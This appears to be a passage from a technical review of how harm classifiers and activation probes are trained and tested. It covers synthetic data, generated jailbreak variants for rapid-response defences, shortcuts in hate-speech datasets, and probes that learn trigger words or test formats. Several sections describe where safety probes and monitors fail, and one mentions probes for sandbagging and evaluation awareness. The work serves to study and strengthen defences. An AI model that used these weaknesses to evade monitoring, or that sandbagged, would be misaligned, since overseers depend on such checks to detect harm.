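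One remedy is to have the same model write the harmless examples too, so that its style no longer predicts the label. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, did this with four generators and tested the probes on other data. The generators' prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test. In detecting chatbot replies that could harm a person, probes trained on 80 generated conversations had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the generator, and probes trained on 590 had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. Probes trained on real conversations from the test sources reached at least 0.98.

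Removing the style cue therefore does not make generated examples as good as real ones, and neither does adding more of them. In one case, probes for recognising whether a reply followed the user's instruction got worse with more examples, falling from 0.78 with 80 to 0.71 with 590, all written by one generator from a general prompt. The harmful-reply probes also relied on more than 80 labels, because Checkervarty used a separate set of 290 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training.

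The same experiments suggest that ten examples may be enough to cover much of one kind of harm, but far less of harm in general. When training and test examples were of the same kind, for instance replies to the same sort of dilemma, a probe typically made half of its total improvement with only 7 to 17 examples. Probes trained on one kind of real harmful reply had a typical AUROC of 0.75 on the other kinds.

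### One observed jailbreak, multiplied a thousand times

Anthropic researchers had already generated far more variants per example in work on jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a defender sees one successful example of each of six attack strategies and has to block other attacks that use the same strategies. A language model makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to write attacks that keep the example's approach but change the harmful request. The defender then trains a classifier on the results and ordinary chatbot messages.

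The best classifier was Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless messages. It cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions of those strategies. The team set its threshold so that the system would refuse the same number of training messages as before.

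Much of this was due to the generated examples. With all of them, an average of about 1.3% of attacks succeeded across the two test sets. With only the observed examples, repeated until the training set was the same size, 12% did. Because the sets were the same size, longer training doesn't explain the difference.

Multiplying the examples a thousandfold worked here, although multiplying them tenfold made results worse in the spam experiment. One likely reason is that the defender wants the classifier to learn a style. All attacks that use one strategy share a format, so a generator that copies the format faithfully reproduces what the classifier needs to detect. The changing requests also supply variety that GPT-4o-mini had to generate in the spam experiment. In addition, Llama Guard 2 had already learned a good deal about harmful requests, whereas a probe starts with random or zero weights.

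The method closest to a probe, a logistic regression on embeddings, did less well. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a small text model computes to represent a whole message. Training on generated attacks roughly halved the number of attacks that got past the regression, but it lost more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard did.

The out-of-distribution test is also fairly easy, since each altered attack is based on a strategy the defender has seen. The harmless messages in training and testing both came from WildChat, while all the attacks came from attack software. Peng and colleagues concede that the low refusal rate may partly reflect a better fit to WildChat. A stricter test would put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks and count how many the guard refused.

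### A safe twin for each unsafe image

That check means building minimal pairs, harmful and harmless examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, generated such pairs for images and used them for training. A language model reads a description of an unsafe image and a note on why it is unsafe, then proposes a small edit, which an image-editing model makes. For example, the edit might turn the cigarette of a child in a classroom into a pencil. The child and the classroom stay the same, so a classifier can't use either to tell the two images apart.

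The team took between 2 and 32 images per class, added safe twins of the unsafe ones, and trained linear probes on the outputs of several image models. On unedited images held out from the original dataset, these probes had higher F1 scores and AUROCs than probes trained without the twins. The editing model's style cannot explain the improvement, because its traces appear only in safe training images, and a probe that relied on them would have done worse on the unedited test images. Part of the gain may come from having more safe examples, which is what helped in the spam experiment. Training the other probes with an equal number of unrelated safe images would show how much of the gain comes from pairing safe images with unsafe ones.

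Making the twins also requires a written reason for each unsafe image, not just a yes-or-no label. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of those that passed, so about one in five were kept. The finished collection has 1,510 pairs.

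## Toxicity datasets that taught classifiers topics, authors and identity words

The LEC and spam results do not show whether the probes learned to detect harm or to recognize the source of a text. Researchers could check this more directly in older classifiers for abusive tweets and comments, because many of those rely on individual words, and researchers can list the words that predict abuse in a dataset.

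The problem begins because abuse is rare. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A team that labels random tweets spends nearly all its money on harmless ones, so most teams collect tweets from places where they expect to find abuse.

### How a keyword search creates a shortcut

On a hypothetical platform, 1% of posts are abusive and 5% mention football, and football posts are no more likely to be abusive than others. A researcher searches it for two phrases. The first, about women as football commentators, returns 250 posts, all of which mention football and 200 of which are abusive. The second, about a cookery show, returns 1,000 posts, none of which mention football and 100 of which are abusive. The table compares this collection with a random sample of 10,000 posts.

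| | Keyword search: abusive | Keyword search: harmless | Random sample: abusive | Random sample: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "football" | 200 | 50 | 5 | 495 |
| Does not contain it | 100 | 900 | 95 | 9,405 |

In the keyword collection, 80% of the football posts are abusive, compared with 10% of the rest. A rule that flags every post containing "football" catches 67% of the abusive posts there and wrongly flags about 5% of the harmless ones. In the random sample, the same rule flags 5% of both abusive and harmless posts, which is no better than guessing. Testing the rule only on posts from the keyword collection would not reveal this failure.

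However, keyword searches save a lot of labeling. This search found 300 abusive posts among 1,250, and finding as many by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels.

### Sports words in the Waseem and Hovy tweets

In 2016, Waseem and Hovy published about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. They found the tweets by searching Twitter for terms likely to turn up abuse. The dataset became the most widely used in the field. Many of its tweets discuss women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football.

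Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in several datasets by pointwise mutual information,

log [P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive))]

which is zero when a word and the label are unrelated. In the example above, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 for "football" in the random sample and 3.3 in the keyword collection. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the ten words most closely tied to abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". The researchers compared them with another Twitter dataset, by Founta and colleagues, which started from a random sample and then raised the share of abuse. Its top ten were all swear words, slurs or insults, such as "idiot" and "asshole".

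They then trained FastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

Removing 25 such topic words from the data lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3 because the terms predicted the label. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. These drops understate the bias because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

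They also trained the classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the others. The table gives macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Entries where the training and test data come from the same dataset are in-distribution scores.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88 | 86 | 76 | 64 | 60 | 62 |
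| Founta | 85 | 87 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 61 |
| Razavi | 72 | 73 | 83 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Warner | 55 | 56 | 49 | 72 | 62 | 53 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61 | 61 | 53 | 62 | 80 | 55 |
| Kumar | 69 | 66 | 63 | 56 | 59 | 70 |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80 on its own data and between 53 and 62 on the other datasets. The Wikipedia and Founta classifiers did almost as well on each other's data as on their own. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since three of the datasets, including Wikipedia and Founta, started from random samples, and the other three, including Waseem and Hovy, started from chosen topics.

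However, the datasets also differ in the kind of abuse they contain. About three-quarters of the abusive texts in the Wikipedia and Founta data contain a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 44% in the Waseem and Hovy data and 33% in Kumar's. Swear words mean much the same on any website, so a classifier that relied only on them would also transfer well between Wikipedia and Founta's Twitter data, but it would miss abuse without swear words.

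### Three accounts that wrote most of the abuse

One account wrote 1,915 (99%) of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets. A random split puts the same accounts in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising the style and topics of three accounts.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) measured how much this had inflated published results. They reran two neural networks that had scored above 90 on these tweets, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar. Both evaluations also contained a more basic error. Badjatiya's team had learned its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test labels. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet often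 appeared in both the training and test sets. The table shows macro F1 after each correction.

| Evaluation | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test data kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on a different set of tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The drop between the second and third rows is only approximate, because the scores in the first two rows cover three classes (racist, sexist, neither) and those in the last two cover only hateful and not hateful. Still, 34.9 is very poor, since calling every tweet harmless would have scored about 32.

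Splitting by user may also have changed the topics. Only eight users had written any racist tweets, and the team kept at least 85% of each class in training, so the most prolific of the eight was always in the training set. The racist test tweets came from the others, who may have written about different subjects. The drop may therefore reflect unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar authors, but a classifier that had learned to recognise hate should have handled both.

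Arango and colleagues also calculated that a rule that only recognised the most prolific racist account and the most prolific sexist account would reach an F1 of 87.

To fix this, they capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset, which left 7,006 training tweets, about half as many as before. On the different set of tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one network and 62 for the other. Those gains overstate the improvement, because 42% of the tweets in that set are hateful and flagging every tweet would have scored 59. Macro F1 rose less, from 47 to 52 and 54, so the networks did somewhat better with the smaller training set.

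### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

A shortcut can also arise in data collected without keyword search. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic.

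The correlation is probably real on the site, because people use the word as an insult. A larger random sample would contain the same correlation. Relying on it makes a classifier more accurate on average, but the resulting mistakes affect people who use the word to describe themselves.

To correct this, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring the toxic share of examples containing each word in line with the overall share. They assumed that article text was harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. They trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages instead.

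They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity words into templates, half of them toxic. The sum of the differences in false-positive rate between identity words fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the same number of random ones, so the content of the added examples mattered. On ordinary held-out comments, AUROC was 0.960 before the correction and 0.959 after it, so the usual test did not reveal the bias or its reduction.

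Template sentences are artificial, and later work used real ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of online comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. Wu and Wei's bag-of-words audit covers two newer toxicity datasets, Civil Comments and ToxicChat.

### HateCheck: testing one function at a time

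Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck* to identify the specific mistakes a classifier makes. It has 3,728 short test sentences in 29 groups, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Each group tests one function, such as handling negation or misspelled slurs. The team chose the functions after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless sentence forms a minimal pair with a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does with "I hate immigrants".

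The team tested BERT fine-tuned on two Twitter datasets, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Founta and colleagues, as well as Perspective, a commercial classifier from Jigsaw. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly.

| What the sentence does | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses hatred of a group | hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 |
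| Negates a hateful statement | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Quotes hate to condemn it | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| Mentions a group neutrally | harmless | 21 | 59 | 84 |
| Praises a group | harmless | 22 | 53 | 54 |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Swears without hate | harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| All 3,728 sentences | | 63 | 60 | 77 |

Flagging every sentence would have scored higher than both BERT models, because 69% of the sentences are hateful. The models had learned that swearing alone isn't hate, but they flagged most sentences objecting to hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". A second commercial product, SiftNinja, did well on most of the harmless groups only because it flagged very little, including just 9% of the hateful sentences.

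The two BERT models differ only in their training data, but they do worst on different groups. The one trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified 35% of test cases about women and about 70% of the same sentences about other groups. The one trained on Founta's tweets did worst on test cases about disabled people, at 37%.

*HateCheck* is better at exposing faults than at certifying a classifier. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing one of its tests shows only that a particular weakness is absent. Its sentences are all in English, average nine words and come mostly from templates. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

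### A random day on Twitter

For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day, rather than by keyword, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The team scored existing classifiers by average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) against recall. The scores averaged 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on older academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

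Most of the contrast with *HateCheck* comes from the base rate. A classifier that ranked texts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts, which is about 69% on the English *HateCheck* and 0.7% on the random tweets. The score of 9.4% on the tweets is therefore far above chance, and the lower score alone does not show that the classifiers had learned shortcuts.

The classifiers' errors are better evidence. Of the 50 tweets scored highest by the best classifier for each language or country, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful, which suggests that the classifiers were partly detecting rude words. They also performed better where the groups targeted in academic datasets matched those targeted on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled examples available. This comparison is weak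 evidence because it covers only twelve languages and countries, and because the base rate of hate also affects precision. India had both the highest average precision and the most hate.

### Whether language models transfer better

Tonneau and colleagues prompted two 8-billion-parameter language models without any training examples. The models generally did worse on the random tweets than classifiers trained on hate speech. Fine-tuning a language model on many datasets at once has worked better. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 650,000 examples from 36 datasets. They tested it on 17 tasks, with and without each test dataset's own training examples in the fine-tuning data.

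| | Prompted only | Test dataset left out of training | Test dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Five basic yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

The second row averages the tasks where the only label is whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous. On these tasks, leaving out the test dataset lowered the score by 5 points, compared with 14 over all tasks, some of which use categories that no other dataset has. Wiegand and colleagues found a much larger drop, roughly 20 points, for the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but the test here is easier because the model still had dozens of other datasets, many of them also from Twitter.

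The results varied a lot between datasets. Training only on the other datasets raised the misogyny score from 59.8 to 78.4, close to the 81.0 the model reached when the misogyny dataset was included. On one hate-speech dataset, the same approach lowered the score from 58.1 to 52.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters failed at most tasks even when trained on all the data, often because it did not answer in the required format.

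Other recent tests show that changes in style still affect classifiers. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate detectors on text written by people and by language models, and most detectors had an F1 at least 0.1 lower on the human text. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg et al. (2026) rewrote toxicity benchmarks in the language of fields such as finance, and safety classifiers then generally detected less harm. However, some of the rewritten texts may have been milder.

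### When the labels themselves disagree

A classifier can also fail on a new dataset because the dataset's annotators defined "hateful" differently. *HateCheck* counts "Death to all capitalists" as harmless because capitalists are not a protected group. *HateDay* includes political groups, so it counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful. A classifier that had learned either definition perfectly would make errors on the other dataset even if it used no shortcuts.

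Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such effects in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They trained a multilingual BERT model on OLID, a set of English tweets labelled for offensive language. Its macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on English texts from MLMA, another hate-speech dataset. They attribute the drop mainly to annotation standards, because OLID emphasises direct insults and MLMA also covers indirect discrimination. But the MLMA texts were collected by searching for identity words, so topics and vocabulary also changed, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the definition. The share of offensive texts changed too. Only 12% of the MLMA test texts were labelled normal, so calling every text offensive would have scored 0.47, higher than the model's score.

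Fine-tuning the model on 500 MLMA labels raised its MLMA score to 0.510 but lowered its OLID score to between 0.25 and 0.69 in three runs. Whatever caused the original gap, a few hundred labels did not teach the model MLMA's standard without making it worse at applying OLID's.

Edman and colleagues saw signs of the same conflict. In three of their datasets, annotators judged whether an offensive or hateful text was aimed at a target. They answered yes for 51% of the training texts in one dataset, 85% in another and 88% in the third. On each of the three, a model trained only on the remaining datasets did worse than the untrained model did with prompting.

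One way to handle differing definitions is to separate them from the reading of the text. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer ten narrower questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group, contains a slur or merely quotes someone else's hate. A small decision tree, trained on one dataset's labels, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. On the training dataset, this method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, but it held up better on other datasets. It also needs ten language model calls per text.

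Shared guidelines don't remove all disagreement either. The *HateDay* annotators trained together until they agreed well, and all three gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. But most tweets are plainly harmless, so the annotators could still have disagreed about many of the hateful ones. The hateful tweets that the best classifiers missed were unusually likely to be ones that one of the three annotators had not considered hateful either.

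## Probes that learned trigger words and phrasing

Researchers could list the words that misled older toxicity classifiers, but a probe's weights apply to activations, which aren't labeled with words. To find out what a probe has learned, researchers have to change the text and see how the classification changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this in *False Sense of Security* (2025) for probes that detect harmful prompts, and concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and typical phrasings instead of harm. The paper was published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

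### From 98% accuracy to almost none

The team used seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the last token's activations at the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. For each training set, they combined at most 500 prompts from one harmful dataset with at most 500 from one harmless dataset, then held out a fifth for testing, which left at most 800 labels for training. Accuracy on the test prompts was above 98% for every combination.

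For the out-of-distribution test, the team trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then ran the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of each test set that the probes flagged.

| Model | BeaverTailsEval: Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
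|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

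The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Probes on larger models did no better. Reading the first or middle layer, or using models without chat training, didn't help much either. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, those variants caught between 23% and 47% of AdvBench.

A shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure. A learning curve on the in-distribution test would have shown almost no error left to remove, so a developer would have had no reason to collect more labels.

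The experiment is a harsh test, though, because each harmful class was small and, like LEC's, came from a single collection. The results are weaker evidence about probes trained on many collections at once than about probes trained this way.

### Three checks on what the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with Naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words. It adds up

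log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

over the words of a prompt and flags the prompt if the total is above zero. Each probability is a frequency in the training data, and the same method works on two- or three-word phrases. On the in-distribution tests, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

For the second check, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless.

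This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like AdvBench, so the probes had no chance to learn to ignore that phrasing. But they can't have relied on phrasing alone, since replacing the harmful words led them to classify up to a third of the prompts as harmless.

Some of the rewritten prompts must also have been very odd. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use words that sounded or looked like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". It is hard to predict how a probe trained on sensible text will classify such prompts. Wang and colleagues could have asked the language models directly whether the rewritten prompts were harmful, which would have shown how many GPT-4o had actually made harmless.

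GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless content. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that phrasing had caused the false alarms, and it probably had. However, a probe that labelled everything unlike AdvBench harmless would get the same result, and the transfer test had already shown that these probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including harmful ones. Wang and colleagues did not test paraphrases of the original harmful prompts as a control. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, that would have shown that they recognised little besides phrasing.

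The last check used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. For example, one is a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but many of the prompts are also short how-to questions, as harmful prompts often are. XSTest also includes 200 harmful prompts with the same alarming words, and running the probes on those would have shown whether they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

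False alarms on XSTest also depend on how the probe is built. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) fitted probes to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, using the largest value of each activation across the prompt at a middle or later layer. These probes flagged at most 1.2% of the same 250 XSTest prompts at thresholds that caught 94% to 98% of new AdvBench prompts. Both the training data and the method differ from Wang's, so it is unclear which explains the lower false-alarm rate.

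### Failed thresholds and failed rankings

Wang's transfer results are accuracies at a threshold fixed in training. Such accuracies can fall sharply even when the probe still scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose every HarmBench prompt scores −1, every harmless prompt scores −3 and the threshold is 0. The probe catches none of the HarmBench prompts, yet its AUROC is 1, and lowering the threshold to −2 would separate the two groups without retraining.

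The Dolly results show that a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. In nine of the 14 cases in the table, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. The worst was the Gemma 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, which flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt. The AUROC on these two sets could still be as high as 0.898, if all the other Dolly prompts scored below all the HarmBench ones. But any threshold that flagged less than 10% of Dolly would catch no HarmBench prompts, so the probe would be useless to an operator who can accept only 1% false positives.

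*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) measured ranking failures and threshold failures separately in models that process images and text. Probes trained on one benchmark had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67 on another, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the second benchmark. The researchers then gave the transferred probes an unfair advantage by choosing their thresholds with the test labels. Their average recall at a 5% false-positive rate was still only 7% to 15%, against 34% to 89% for the probes trained on the second benchmark, so the problem was the transferred probes' ranking, which a new threshold could not fix.

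The probes Schwarz tested responded to both harm and topic. His main test used 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it for an authorised investigation. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the original thresholds flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests, because nearly everything about malware scored high.

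Schwarz then chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and applied them to the rest. The average of the missed-harm and false-alarm rates was still 23% to 33%. Other types of probe trained on the same 200 labels made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

A probe's threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks examples fairly well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the threshold fixed on new domains raised the false-positive rate to 77–94%, although the probe still ranked examples better than chance on most new datasets. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples from the new domain to set the threshold, even if the probe's weights can stay the same.

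### Why an AUROC below 0.10 is not a sign of missing information

*False Sense of Security* tests whether probes rely on phrasing by keeping the phrasing and replacing the harmful words. *The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls linear probes "sophisticated keyword counters" in its title. It reports that removing the words that best predict the label lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

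The drop shows that the probes depended on those words, but an AUROC of 0.10 doesn't mean that the remaining text had no information about the label. Scores unrelated to the label would give an AUROC of about 0.5. At 0.10, the harmless prompt scores higher than the harmful one in 90% of pairs, so multiplying every score by −1 would give an AUROC of 0.90. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that an AUROC of 0 belongs to a perfect classifier whose two classes have been swapped.

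The stripped prompts must therefore have differed systematically, and the probes ranked that difference in the wrong direction. Reversing the probes' scores would not help an operator, because a reversed probe that scores above 0.90 on stripped prompts would score 0 on intact ones. *Testing the Test* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, also warns that a reversed ranking can arise when the classes overlap. The direction can then change from one test to the next, so reversing the scores would not reliably fix the problem.

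Removing words may itself have caused the reversal. Harmful prompts probably lost more of their content than harmless ones did, so if the probe gives low scores to fragments, it would rank the harmful prompts lowest.

Removing the word "bomb" from "How to make a bomb" also removes the harm. A person who saw only the remaining words couldn't tell whether the request was dangerous, and a perfect detector of harm would do no better than chance. Any good classifier's AUROC should therefore drop sharply, whether or not the classifier relies on shortcuts.

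This objection is weaker when a probe is meant to detect a property of the model rather than of the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Filtering out the passages that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. A model can sandbag without any sign of it in the text, and developers hope probes will catch those cases.

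*The Illusion of Intent* also describes a better test, in which harmful and harmless prompts share the same vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test. Training probes on such pairs improved their performance substantially, although the paper calls this a preliminary pilot.

### Probes that beat word counts

Naive Bayes succeeded on Wang's datasets, so words were enough to separate the classes. As with Wu and Wei's bag-of-words baseline, this doesn't show that the probes used those words. To find out, researchers need to test the probes on prompts that a word-count classifier gets wrong.

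In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained and tested classifiers on all 450 prompts of XSTest, both harmful and harmless. The harmful prompts reuse the alarming words of the harmless ones, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos trained on seven groups of related prompts and tested on the eighth. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five letters, had an AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four language models scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

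The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a dataset from other writers that contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

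Schwarz's pairs lead to a similar conclusion. Two text-only classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts as his probes scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test data, but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The probes also lost accuracy on the pairs, but at 0.701 to 0.860 they stayed well above chance. Together these results suggest that probes detect more than vocabulary, and that much of what else they detect is whether a request sounds dangerous.

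### What the activations contain

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to use this understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers on each dataset were correct. The datasets included HarmBench and AdvBench, where probes on the same three models had caught fewer than half of the prompts.

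The comparison slightly favors the models. It covers only original prompts from four datasets, not the rewritten prompts and XSTest, which had caused the false alarms. A model also computes new activations when it reads a question about a prompt, so its correct answer doesn't prove that the same information was already present at the last token of the prompt alone.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added to the end of each prompt an instruction to classify the message, and placed the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on datasets not used in training by up to about 4 points, and it worked about as well when the classes were just called "A" and "B". They don't claim that the probe detects harm itself.

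Schwarz tested more directly whether the prompt's own activations distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. He trained new classifiers, linear and non-linear, on four-fifths of his 70 pairs, or about 112 labels, and tested them on the rest. Their AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995, so the activations do contain information that separates the two kinds of request. Training on AdvBench and Alpaca had done little to make the earlier probes use that information, because detecting a dangerous topic was enough to predict the labels in those datasets.

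Shortcuts could still partly explain even this result. A word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the wording still revealed most of the answer, perhaps through verbs such as "analyse" and "deploy". The classifiers trained on activations kept an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two further collections with 337 pairs in total. But language models generated candidates for all the collections using the same criteria, and Schwarz selected the pairs, so patterns in the models' writing could carry over from one collection to another.

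### Training on paired formats

Some remedies change the probe's training. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to flag a text only when several parts of it contain evidence of harmful intent. This reduced false positives on prompts with sensitive biological terms. The method seems less suited to probes that learned phrasing, because phrasing often runs through a whole prompt.

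Paired training changes the examples so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried it on probes that separate test questions from ordinary user messages. Earlier researchers had trained such probes and taken their success as evidence that language models can tell when someone is evaluating them. But unlike user messages, test questions usually follow a fixed template, such as a question with four options.

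Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. One class contained 1,076 questions from standard benchmarks, and the other contained the same number of user messages, matched for length. A language model then rewrote user messages as benchmark questions. She used the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue, as evaluation prompts in a casual format. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that each class contained both formats. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

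| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual opening lines | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format per class | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Both formats in each class | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned the format. It classified nearly every user message rewritten into a template as an evaluation, and it missed every line from MuTual. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without a template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

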